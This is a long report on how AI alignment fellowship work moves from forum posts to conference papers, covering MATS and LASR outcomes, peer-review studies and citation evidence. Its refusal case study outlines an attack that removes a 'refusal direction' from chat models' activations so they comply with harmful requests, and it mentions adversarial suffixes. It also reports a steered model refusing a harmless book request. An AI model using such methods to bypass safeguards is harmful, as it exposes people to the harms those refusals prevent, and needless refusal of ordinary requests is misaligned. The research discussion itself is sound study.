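This may be a coincidence. The deadlines fall in January, May and September, so a programme ending on any date would have one within about four months. But the deadlines affect what scholars work on. The 2024 extension ran from 1 April to 25 July. The NeurIPS deadline was on 22 May, and the deadline for an ICML interpretability workshop was a week later. MATS reported that such deadlines tend to be important milestones and shape scholars' "approach and focus".

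A scholar who started that extension on its first day had just over seven weeks to prepare a NeurIPS submission. That was enough time to finish a promising experiment and write it up, but probably not enough to start again if the experiment failed. A forum post has no deadline, so its author can wait for one more result.

Scholars also tend to write the paper during the extension, when mentors usually meet them less often. Advice from past scholars included planning for a mentor's absence. MATS has research managers to fill some of the gap. In 2024, its two research managers in London met with scholars weekly and helped with conference papers. Even so, MATS concluded that many scholars would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines, because they tended to focus on hands-on tasks and neglect project management.

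### How LASR Labs gets a paper out of three months

In 2024, LASR Labs advertised a 12-week programme in which teams of four would "publish a paper and accompanying blog post". Its 2026 advertisement, for a 13-week programme starting in January 2027, describes the output as an academic paper and doesn't list a post. LASR Labs told applicants that every team works towards a paper, unlike in programmes built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration.

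The requirement has changed less than its wording, since in both years a team could submit a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. A team can meet it just by putting its paper on arXiv. Teams may still write posts, whether or not the advertisement mentions them.

LASR's best results have become more impressive. In 2024 it reported that four of the five groups in its previous cohort had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. By 2026 it reported three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, one of them chosen for a talk, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. It presented these as highlights and didn't give the number of teams, so a success rate can't be calculated.

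Much of the difference from MATS comes from working in teams. Participants spend the first week comparing projects, which leaves twelve weeks for research and writing. If each works 40 hours a week, a team of four has 1,920 hours, and a 150-hour conversion would take about 8% of that time. One person can also write the introduction while another finishes the experiments. But a team has to commit to its question after a week, while MATS scholars can spend longer looking for one.

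### How many scholars publish, and in what form?

The best data on what scholars publish come from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid-2024. It covered people from the first four programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS reported that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45%). The report doesn't make clear whether that 45% is a share of all respondents (about 32 people) or only of those who had published (about 22).

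The published results show that posts were common, which fits the sequence described above, but they don't show how many people released the same work as both a post and a paper. People with nothing to report may also have been less likely to reply, so the true share who had published could be below 68%.

Respondents gave MATS more credit for getting work published than for making it better. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS sped up publication by more than six months for 10%, and by one to six months for another 14%. Only 8% said MATS had made the quality "much higher". That 8% reflects the whole fellowship, including mentorship, not just the effect of turning a post into a paper. It also leaves out smaller improvements, which others may have seen in their publications, since some alumni chose "somewhat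 higher" when describing other achievements.

A second set of figures covers the 36 scholars in the 2024 extension. MATS reported that about 75% of them published in some form, including papers, forum posts and code, but it used 57% for two different measures. In the summary, MATS wrote that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 15 people, or 43% of the cohort. Later in the document, it wrote that about 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be 20 or 21 people.

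The lower figure looks more likely. MATS got follow-up responses from 18 scholars about five months after the extension, and its career percentages come from those responses. If the publication figures do too, 14 of the 18 (78%) may have published something and 8 of those 14 (57%) may have had a paper accepted, which is close to the numbers in the summary. No whole number of people out of 18, or out of the full cohort of 36, rounds to 57%. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, and with half the cohort missing, even the correct percentage would be rough.

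MATS reports that at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, just before this extension, mentors judged 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed capable of achieving a first-author paper at a top conference. Both versions of the 57% figure are lower, even though they count papers by any author and may include less selective venues. But the mentors were judging ability, and five months is a short time to get a paper accepted. A scholar whose first submission failed could still have succeeded with a later one.

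Newer figures come from advertisements. When advertising its winter 2026 cohort, MATS claimed more than 115 arXiv papers and 5,200 citations. In its autumn 2026 advertisement, it claimed more than 200 publications and 12,300 citations, from 527 alumni. "Publications" may include more than arXiv papers, which would exaggerate the growth. The totals also don't show what share of alumni have published, because scholars often write papers together and some write many.

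### Do papers help scholars get jobs?

Scholars worry about their publication record. At the end of the summer 2023 MATS programme, 75% still considered it an obstacle to a career in alignment. After the following winter's programme, over 60% did, and MATS named publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles.

In the 2024 alumni survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round. Asked how MATS had helped them in hiring, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital", meaning achievements an employer can easily recognise. A paper counts, but so does a reference from a well-known mentor or simply having been at MATS. One person wrote that their new skills and a workshop paper "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". Another had about ten project ideas and didn't want to write one up, "get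 some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion".

The extension's results suggest that publishing was not enough for the most competitive jobs. Of the 18 scholars who answered the follow-up, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some work related to it. Three had no paid position. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and managed it. One person had taken a technical job outside safety at such a company.

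Later figures for the whole programme look better. In MATS's 2026 count, about 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. But stronger researchers are more likely to get both a paper and a job, and neither source compares scholars who had published a paper with similar scholars who had only written posts, so the figures can't show how much the paper helped.

Competition for jobs gives scholars a reason to publish in every form they can. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS described hiring in the field as hyper-selective and concluded that AI automation was raising the standard expected of people. A scholar who can't tell which employers read the forums and which look for conference papers can publish both to reduce the risk of being overlooked.

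### The case for not aiming at prestigious venues

AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for people on the edge of the field, doesn't push its participants towards selective conferences. Remmelt Ellen, one of its founders, defended this approach after a critic found only two papers from 2022 or later credited to the camp, one in a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop.

Ellen replied that the organisers had never optimised for papers, though some had appeared anyway. The camp was meant to let people learn by doing and find out whether the work suited them. Ellen thought outsiders should also count forum posts, and pointed to a list of about 50 outputs from past camps. Published papers were useful afterwards as a "sanity check", and a fall in papers, grants and jobs from one edition to the next would have been a bad sign. But Ellen did not think programmes should aim for prestigious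 venues.

Ellen argued that most groundbreaking safety research first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. That is probably true, but it proves little, since machine learning as a whole makes little use of journals. Ellen's warning that programmes can game measures of prestige is more convincing. If funders judge a programme by its conference papers, the organisers have a reason to choose projects that are likely to produce a paper and applicants who have published before.

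The critic answered that peer review is a basic check that work is new and clearly explained, and that conferences had helped them meet experienced researchers. The two were partly describing different kinds of programme. One camp participant had spent about ten hours a week on their project and guessed that the whole team had put in 12 to 15 person-weeks. A four-person LASR team has 48 person-weeks after choosing its project. A required paper would take a much larger share of the camp's time than of LASR's, and many camp participants are still deciding whether they want to do research.

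### What do mentors, programmes and funders want?

Mentors mostly want the research to get done. In the winter 2023–24 survey, the benefits they named most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. MATS reported that for 95% of them, time spent on an additional scholar would have come out of their own work. A finished paper makes up for some of this time, since mentors are often co-authors. Some mentors recruit people to write papers. Neel Nanda, whose grokking post arXiv had twice refused, advertised in 2025 for people who wanted supervision to write an interpretability paper. He reported having supervised more than 30 MATS papers.

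A mentor may lose interest in a paper before the scholar does. Once an experiment has answered the mentor's question, the mentor may prefer a follow-up experiment to three more weeks of formatting and literature review. The scholar may need the paper more, because they don't have a publication record.

Programmes have to show applicants and donors that they work, and papers are easy to count. In advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported more than 150 papers and an h-index of 37 (37 papers with at least 37 citations each). By January the h-index was 40. A scholar can add to the paper count by turning an existing post into a paper, but not by writing a second post with a new result. A programme that relied heavily on the count would therefore have a reason to prefer the conversion, even when the new result was more useful.

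MATS doesn't seem to rely completely on publications. It also advertises the jobs its alumni take and the organisations they found, and it discourages applicants who mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal". But in its review of the 2024 extension, MATS resolved to keep encouraging scholars to aim for publications and to emphasise "legible outputs", the phrase Krueger had used in 2023 for what funders should demand.

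Funders want evidence that their money produces good research or good researchers, and they can't read everything that scholars write. Much of MATS's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that made two donations totaling about $15.5 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page. The page lists amounts and dates but no conditions, so it doesn't show whether papers influenced the decision to donate.

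MATS has changed how it funds the extension, which has probably reduced the pressure on individual scholars. In 2024, scholars had to raise their own money for it from outside funders, which meant explaining unfinished work to grantmakers. MATS now arranges a stipend, housing and computing costs for everyone it accepts. It still has to convince its own donors, but scholars can spend the end of the main programme on research instead of grant applications.

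These interests differ most when a scholar finds a job. The scholar from the winter 2026 cohort recommended applying for jobs during the extension rather than the main programme, because during the main programme a good reference from a mentor was worth more than time spent on interviews. The scholar also said that MATS is very happy for people to leave the extension early for full-time work. A scholar who gets an offer based on a post and a reference may have little reason to finish the paper, although the mentor and the programme would still benefit from it. A scholar without an offer may keep revising a paper for one more conference after the mentor has moved on to another question.

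## Does writing the paper make the research better?

Papers based on forum posts tend to improve on them, at least in the cases that are easy to compare. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from peer review. An author who writes for strangers has to define terms and support claims that forum regulars might have accepted without argument. A literature search can show that part of the idea is old or reveal a competing method to test against. Reviewers can demand experiments that the author would rather not run.

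Authors can get the first two benefits without submitting anything. But in practice the causes overlap, because an author who expects a reviewer to ask for a comparison will often add it in advance.

### Steering GPT-2: from striking examples to benchmark scores

In May 2023, Alex Turner and several colleagues published the forum post "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector". It described a way to change what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations at one layer. They subtract one set from the other, multiply the difference by a strength *c*, and add the result while the model processes a user's prompt:

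new activations = old activations + *c* × ("Love" activations − "Hate" activations)

Given the opening "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL continued with an insult. With the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The post included some measurements, but samples like this one made it memorable.

Three months later Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, turned the work into a preprint. The authors' summary for the forum, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, lists the new tests:

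- The team took 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings, and added a "wedding" vector to the model. It predicted sentences about weddings better and did about as well as before on the rest.
- With the vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% normally.
- On a test of general knowledge, the vector made almost no difference.
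- The extra computing time, as a share of the total, shrank as models got larger.

These results made the authors more confident that steering left a model's other abilities intact. At this stage the paper had strengthened the post's claims without overturning any of them. It had also taken a lot of work. Gavin Leech, who joined as technical writer, lists 190 hours on the paper, though that total may include later versions. Rice and Manheim together spent less time than that on the agent designs paper.

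A retitled version of the preprint, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, claimed state-of-the-art results, meaning better than any other known method. Turner and colleagues later withdrew that claim in the version they wrote for the ICLR 2025 conference. On one standard test, steering cut the toxicity of a model's text by 20%, while the best rival method cut it by 29%. On a second dataset, from the message board /pol/, the reductions were 6% for steering and 37% for the best rival. The steered text there was also much less fluent, with a score of 48.0 against 19.3 for the unsteered model (lower is better).

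The results for changing the sentiment of film reviews were similar. Steering turned positive reviews negative 40% of the time, about twice the rate of the unsteered model, compared with 47% for the best rival method. The 2023 summary described control "without damaging the model's performance on unrelated tokens", but the ICLR abstract claims only that the method "sometimes" preserves performance on other tasks.

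Anyone who read only the post would probably have overrated the method, but so would anyone who read the preprint that claimed state-of-the-art results. The correction came from testing the method against more rivals on more data, not from rewriting the work as a paper. The paper attributes the change to stronger methods that had come out since and to its own standardised tests. It doesn't say whether a reviewer asked for those tests.

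Forum readers had asked for something similar two years earlier. Dan Hendrycks asked how the method differed from "task vectors", an existing technique that adds and subtracts changes to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The authors gathered their scattered notes on earlier work into one appendix and added a paragraph on the difference. Hendrycks also wanted a numerical comparison, and another reader agreed that a peer reviewer could reasonably ask for one on toxicity.

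The ICLR version has a table that places the two techniques side by side in the literature, but its toxicity and sentiment tests compare against other methods, not task vectors. The forum request therefore improved the explanation but didn't lead to the experiment, and the same is apparently true of everything that followed.

The main text of the ICLR version also leaves out a failure that researchers planning to use the method would want to know about. In the post, the authors reported that they had spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French, without finding one. A commenter soon found one that worked on a smaller model, although the French was close to gibberish.

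### Refusal: most of the new work came before the reviews

The forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024) came from the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort and appeared in late April 2024. Its authors called it a preview of a paper. The preprint, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), followed about seven weeks later.

The researchers wanted to know how chat models refuse harmful requests. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, which can be written as a vector *r* of length 1. Whenever a component of the model produced an output *x*, they removed the part of it that pointed along *r*:

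new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

When the researchers removed the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it instead, the models refused harmless ones. One declined to list five books about machine learning, describing the request as "unethical and potentially harmful".

The post covered ten models and tested the attack on 100 harmful instructions. The researchers checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and had another model judge whether it was safe. The paper extended the result to 13 models, compared the attack with other ways of bypassing refusal and checked whether it damaged the models' general abilities. It also analysed how some adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text added to a prompt, stop models from refusing.

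The extra tests revealed limits of the attack that weren't in the post. The attack worked much less well on the Llama-2 models with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The attack barely changed most general ability scores, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* already included the 13 models, the comparison and the ability tests in its first preprint. That version was released on 17 June, while the paper was still under review, so these additions did not come from conference reviewers. The paper later appeared at an ICML workshop, according to its listing, and at the main NeurIPS conference. The reviewers may have improved the final version, but the largest visible improvements came earlier.

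The forum's share of the credit is harder to judge. When a reader asked whether the altered models still worked properly, Andy Arditi, the first author, replied that the team already planned to test this for the paper, using MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and measuring how well the models predicted large collections of ordinary text. Arditi also promised to look more carefully at whether the direction already existed before safety training. The comments may have raised the priority of these tests, but the team would probably have run at least some of them anyway.

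The comments clearly did change the post's discussion of earlier work. Hendrycks claimed that the post duplicated a 2023 paper on "representation engineering", a family of methods for reading and altering a model's internal states. Arditi disputed this in detail, arguing that the earlier paper had made a model refuse more often, whereas the new result was a reliable way to stop refusals without making the output incoherent. But Arditi accepted that the post should have cited the paper. Within two days, the authors had added a section on related work and removed the instructions for citing the post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up.

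The new section conceded that the work on making models refuse harmless requests overlapped significantly with earlier results. A journal reviewer might have made the same complaint months later. A literature search before posting would have avoided the argument. Arditi said the paper was always going to have a related-work section.

Even the corrected version of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* left many readers believing that it introduced steering vectors, according to a later comment by one of its supervisors, evidently Neel Nanda. Nanda had thought it was already widely accepted that most concepts correspond to single directions, and felt the team had "accidentally claimed some credit" for that broader finding.

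The post better explains how the project developed. The authors had first tried to trace the circuit of components responsible for refusal. They found a rough outline but learned little from it, so they moved on to directions. Nanda later described the final result as a "fallback idea". Conference papers usually present the successful method and include less about the months spent on a failed one, although knowing about the failed attempt might save time for another team starting the same search.

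### Steering Llama 2: a paper that came before its post

In the third pair, the preprint came before the post. It appeared in December 2023, and the post, *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, summarised it in January 2024. The final version, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), came out that August at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

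The method averages the difference in activations over many pairs of contrasting answers, while the GPT-2 work used a single pair of prompts. Among other things, the team used the method to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe.

In the comments, readers argued over whether steering worked better than fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). One was impressed that steering reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's own fine-tuning had achieved. Another questioned whether this was the most fine-tuning could do, since Meta might not have tried very hard. To settle it, one participant proposed using the same examples to compute a steering vector and to fine-tune the layer where the vector is added, with the rest of the model fixed, and comparing the results.

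This is as specific as a good referee report, and it addressed one of the paper's main claims. In the first abstract, Rimsky and colleagues wrote that their method outperformed fine-tuning. In the ACL version, they claim more modestly that it has an effect over and above fine-tuning and system prompts. The second claim allows for using steering and fine-tuning together and doesn't require steering to be the better of the two.

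The commenters may have influenced this change, and so may ACL's reviewers, whose reports are normally private. The authors may also have reconsidered the wording on their own. The post and the reviews both came between the two versions, so the order of events can't distinguish these explanations the way it can for the refusal paper.

| Pair | What the paper adds | How the claims changed | What one version leaves out |
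|---|---|---|---|
| Steering GPT-2 | Large-scale tests, then newer models and rival methods | The authors withdrew a claim to be state of the art and admitted a loss of fluency | The paper's main text omits the failed search for a French vector |
| Refusal | Three more models, rival attacks, tests of general ability, an analysis of suffixes | The main result survived, with exceptions for some models and tests | The paper gives less of the story of how the project changed course |
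| Steering Llama 2 | The full experiments behind a short summary | "Better than fine-tuning" became "useful on top of fine-tuning" | The post omits most of the technical detail |

These pairs show what can happen but don't prove that it usually does. All three are about altering activations, and some people worked on more than one. They are also unusually successful projects, with readers willing to argue over details. Comparing posts with their papers leaves out posts whose authors tried to write a paper but gave up when they found that the result didn't hold up, though writing may have done the most good in those cases.

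Publication did not settle the science either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested seven kinds of prompt for building steering vectors. All seven worked on average, but results varied widely from one example to the next, and steering often had the opposite of the intended effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven categories of refusal and found that they corresponded to distinct directions, so the single-direction account was incomplete. Both corrections came from new experiments run after the original papers were out, and it would be unfair to expect a referee with a few hours to have found them.

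### What happens to papers under review in other sciences?

The best-known study comes from medicine. *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine* (Goodman, Berlin and colleagues, 1994) compared the submitted and final versions of 111 papers that the journal had accepted. Forty-four experts who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the manuscripts on 34 aspects of quality, each on a five-point scale.

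The average score rose by 0.23 points from 3.5, or about 6% of the scale's range. The gain was small, but 33 of the 34 aspects improved. The largest gains were in how authors discussed their study's limits, how far they generalised, how they reported statistical uncertainty and how strongly they worded their conclusions. The weaker half of the manuscripts improved two to three times as much as the stronger half.

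The two steering papers changed in roughly those ways and ended up claiming less. But the *Annals* result combines the effects of the reviews with those of close editing by the journal's editors, which machine learning conferences don't provide. The *Annals* study also had no comparison group of authors who revised their papers for the same length of time without reviews.

*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* (Klein, Broadwell and colleagues, 2016) matched about 12,000 arXiv papers with their journal versions and used software to measure how similar the texts were. Most had changed very little. That is a reason to doubt that journals usually transform a paper, but text similarity is a crude measure, because a very small edit can change "outperforms" to "complements" or correct a number that the whole argument depends on.

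Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature*, compared content using a checklist of information that a biomedical paper should give, such as how the researchers chose their sample size. The published versions of 56 preprints reported 4.7 percentage points more of the items than the preprints did. The checklist measures how well researchers describe their work, so a badly designed experiment can score well if it is described in full.

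COVID-19 provided a harder test, because researchers were posting preprints in a hurry. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of preprints from early 2020 with those of the published papers. It found a distinct change in the conclusions of 17.2% of the abstracts on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes didn't reverse or substantially alter the conclusion. The number of figures and tables also changed little.

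These four studies agree fairly well, given that they used methods as different as expert ratings, software, a checklist and a reading of abstracts. On average, review modestly improves papers that eventually get published, mostly in their reporting and caution. All four studies leave out papers that journals rejected and nobody published, so they don't measure how well review keeps bad work out. The averages also obscure the rare cases where a reviewer finds a fatal mistake.

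Reviewers probably miss more mistakes than they find. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training made little difference. Several reviewers together should catch more than one does, unless they all overlook the same errors.

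Machine learning may benefit more from review than these results suggest. If a referee would have preferred a different control group, medical researchers can't rerun a finished trial. An alignment researcher who has tested a method on one model can often test it on another within days, and ICLR gives authors about two weeks to respond to reviews. So a reviewer's request is more likely to produce new evidence in machine learning. But conference reviewers handle several papers at once under a deadline, and some have a chatbot do the work.

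Conference organisers have tried to improve the reviews themselves. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague criticisms and questions that the submission already answered. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% updated their reviews. A more specific review should be easier to act on, but the experiment did not show whether the papers improved.

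### Do forum comments do the same job?

Comments on a popular post arrive faster than referee reports and can be just as technical. Turner and colleagues had written that steering worked better with a pair of prompts than with "Love" alone. One commenter tested this by comparing outputs blind, and judged the text from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the text from the pair more loving 12 times. They picked each as more coherent equally often. Turner replied that the evidence for pairing came from early tests with other prompts and that there was no experiment ready to cite. A referee could also have questioned the pairing, but referees rarely run experiments to check a claim.

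Authors can also add to a post in the comments. One of Turner's co-authors used them to explain why GPT-2 still wrote sensible text after the team added enormous vectors. The model rescales its activations before each processing step, so a huge vector at one position doesn't overwhelm the others.

The exchange is also public, so later readers can see the criticism alongside the claim. A LessWrong moderator suggested thinking of a post as a journal submission rather than a finished paper, with the comments as its review. On this view, Hendrycks's complaint about missing literature was the kind of comment that review is meant to produce.

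One weakness of the analogy is that nobody on a forum has to answer. An editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors run a comparison, while forum authors can thank the commenter and move on. The task-vector comparison shows how easily a reasonable request can be dropped. Critics can also stop commenting. A machine learning researcher who sided with Hendrycks complained that a moderator had nitpicked him when he raised an important point, and that other experts had stopped commenting because of responses like that.

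Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had broader doubts about whether forum readers could do the work of referees. He raised them in a discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts* about using LessWrong's annual review of its best posts to evaluate alignment research. Shah predicted, without much confidence, that the reviewers wouldn't engage well with details. He said commenters on the two forums didn't seem very good at this already, and typical ones didn't seem "familiar enough with ML to judge details in ML papers".

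Shah expected people to repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether a line of work was worth doing. Another participant thought the forums offered plenty of review of whether research was important, but little of whether its details were sound. Shah replied that academic reviewers typically concentrate on the details. They usually accept a problem as important if their field already does.

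This division is useful, but it leaves a gap in academic review. A machine learning referee can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion without asking whether the conclusion would help anyone control a dangerous AI system. Forum readers ask that question constantly. When an author is deciding what to work on next, an objection about importance, even a familiar one, can be more useful than a comment about a missing error bar.

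Shah argued that reviewers could fix confused posts only if they reasoned better than the authors. Someone objected that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors. Shah agreed that the claim was too strong, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many problems.

Readers did engage with details in the comments on the steering and refusal posts, which counts against the strongest version of Shah's view. But both posts were famous by the forum's standards. His description better fits the technical post on controlling AI agents, which drew 128 points and no comments. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of alignment posts and counted how many received a comment identifying a specific technical flaw.

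The most useful feedback may be private. Shah said he reviewed papers in detail but usually sent his comments only to the authors. Making them public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to explain everything to readers with different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. A LessWrong organiser added that some posts had received a close reading in a private document before they appeared. A fellowship scholar with a good mentor and a few willing colleagues can get this kind of review without a forum or a conference.

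### Which kind of feedback suits which kind of work?

Referees help most with experimental results, particularly claims that one method beats another. Choosing which methods to compare against requires knowing a large literature, and running the comparisons is dull enough that authors benefit from being made to do it. Both steering papers overstated how their methods compared with others. An author can apply the same standards without submitting by asking a machine learning researcher outside the project which comparisons they would demand.

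Forum readers are better placed than conference reviewers to assess arguments about alignment itself, such as why a training method might produce a deceptive model. They know earlier versions of the argument, many of which never appeared in a journal, and can point to an assumption that a critic attacked years ago. A conference reviewer who hasn't seen the argument before may spend most of the review asking for experiments. But if the argument relies on decision theory or philosophy of mind, a philosophy journal's referee may assess it better than conference reviewers or LessWrong readers.

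It makes sense to post surprising results on the forum first if they are easy to reproduce. The French vector and the blind trial both came from readers who could run the code themselves. An experiment that needs a large computing budget or private access to a company's model won't attract this kind of help, so its author depends more on people who will read the method closely.

Narrow technical work benefits from review because a conference will at least assign it some readers. The *Annals* results also suggest that inexperienced authors gain more than experienced ones, if their manuscripts start out weaker. An established researcher with critical colleagues may already have heard everything a referee would tell them.

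Checking a claim to be first takes a specialist, who could be on the forum or on a review panel. Hendrycks spotted the missing citation in the refusal post within a day or two, but only because he knew the earlier paper and happened to see the post. The complaint that alignment researchers rediscover existing methods suggests that forum authors can't count on this. An author can search the literature and ask the people whose work comes closest what is new. This takes a few hours and needs no submission, and if nothing is new, it saves the time of writing the paper.

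## What credit does the formal version bring?

A paper can benefit its authors even if the research is no better than in the post. Other researchers may cite it, people who never visit the forums may take it more seriously than a post, and employers or funders may treat it as evidence of ability.

### Do papers get more citations than posts?

David Manheim gave one of the few sets of citation counts for alignment work that began on a forum. As of August 2022, the Goodhart's law paper had seven citations from its first year and 50 more since. The MTAIR report and the agent designs paper had both gone onto arXiv the year before, and Google hadn't yet recorded a citation of either. These two were newer, but their counts show that posting to arXiv doesn't guarantee citations.

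Comparing the Goodhart's law paper's 57 citations with a forum post that has none would prove little. Google Scholar indexes posts inconsistently, so it may miss citations of them. Once a paper exists, researchers will probably cite it even if they read the post instead. Authors are also likely to turn the posts they expect to do best into papers.

Authors are fairly good at predicting which of their papers will be cited more. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), researchers ranked their own conference submissions, and the papers they ranked high later got significantly more citations than the ones they ranked low. Someone who turned only their best post into a paper would therefore see it get more citations than their other posts even if the conversion had no effect. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that authors who expect few citations may also choose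 a less competitive conference to improve their chances of acceptance.

Large differences in citations between published and unpublished papers are hard to interpret. According to *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023), computer science preprints that later appeared in a journal or at a conference had a median of 10 citations, while those that never did had a median of 1. More than a third of the unpublished ones had no citations at all, compared with about a tenth of the published ones. But we would see the same medians if publication had no effect and journals and conferences picked papers that were going to get a median of 10 citations anyway.

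*Is preprint the future of science?* (2021) covers 69.4 million papers and finds that those with a preprint get about twice as many citations, but even a sample this large doesn't show how many citations those papers would have had without one.

*Twin Papers* (2022) shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It tests whether having "learning" in the title increases a paper's impact, which it shouldn't. In a sample from two theory conferences and two machine learning conferences, a simple comparison gives an effect of 0.132, but only because machine learning papers get more citations and often have "learning" in the title. Comparing matched pairs of papers gives an effect of −0.017, which is practically zero.

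Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, compared more similar papers. Top computer science conferences had accepted all 4,392 papers in their sample, and all were on arXiv, but some were posted there before acceptance and others after. Papers posted before acceptance had about 65% more expected citations in the following calendar year (a factor of e^0.5029), after adjusting for the conference, the time on arXiv and the h-index of the most-cited author.

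Feldman and colleagues stressed that this doesn't show cause and effect, because they didn't control for paper quality. Authors who are confident in a result may post it at once, while those with doubts may wait for the reviews.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tried to control for quality, although they mainly wanted to know whether early posting helps a paper get accepted. They took 1,486 ICLR submissions that were on arXiv before the reviewing deadline and matched each with one that wasn't but was similar on 18 measures, including topic, length and the authors' previous citations. The early papers still got about 2.13 times as many citations over three years, which suggested that they were better in some way the matching had missed.

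The team then corrected for quality, using later citations as a stand-in. In a simple comparison, early papers had an advantage of about ten percentage points in acceptance rate. After the correction, the advantage was less than four points in seven of nine versions of the analysis, and it wasn't statistically significant in four of the nine.

This correction works only if early posting doesn't itself increase citations, but Jan Brauner expected posting on arXiv to do so. If Brauner is right, some of the 2.13 comes from exposure, and the correction removes too much. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption with their data. So one team found a citation advantage that might be due to quality, and the other treated much the same advantage as evidence of quality. An alignment researcher can't use either result to work out how many citations a preprint would add,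 especially since neither study included forum posts.

Both teams called for a randomised trial. A fellowship could run a small one by taking 40 finished posts whose authors all want a paper, paying to turn 20 of them, chosen at random, into papers, and counting citations of the posts and papers two years later. With so few posts, the trial would detect only a large effect, but it would avoid the bias that arises when authors choose their favourite posts to convert.

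Even if preprints bring more citations on average, most authors will get less than the average. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) finds that citations are concentrated in a few papers, and more so among preprints than among journal articles.

### Does a paper change how outsiders see the work?

Outside researchers now have less reason to ignore a preprint just because no journal has published it. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports a long-term rise in journals citing preprints with no editorial selection, although the rise stalled during the COVID-19 pandemic. An author who only wants a version that academics are willing to cite may therefore get most of the benefit by posting to arXiv, without submitting to a conference.

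Manheim thought the agent designs paper was worthwhile even with no recorded citations, because it gave people "a more authoritative reference" for its arguments than they had before. That benefit is plausible, but it is one co-author's opinion. Nobody seems to have shown outside researchers the same alignment work in both formats and asked how much they trusted each version.

Elazar and colleagues found no evidence that a signed preprint counts against newcomers if reviewers find it and don't recognise their name or university. Before the correction for quality, early posting came with an advantage of 2.4 percentage points for papers from the ten top-ranked institutions, 12.1 points for the next 90 and 12.2 points for the rest. The margins of error overlap, so the differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that early posting mainly helps famous institutions.

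### How much luck is there in a conference acceptance?

NeurIPS has twice measured the consistency of its peer review by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

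| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee had rejected. An acceptance is therefore useful evidence about a paper, but a single rejection is much weaker evidence than many first-time authors probably think.

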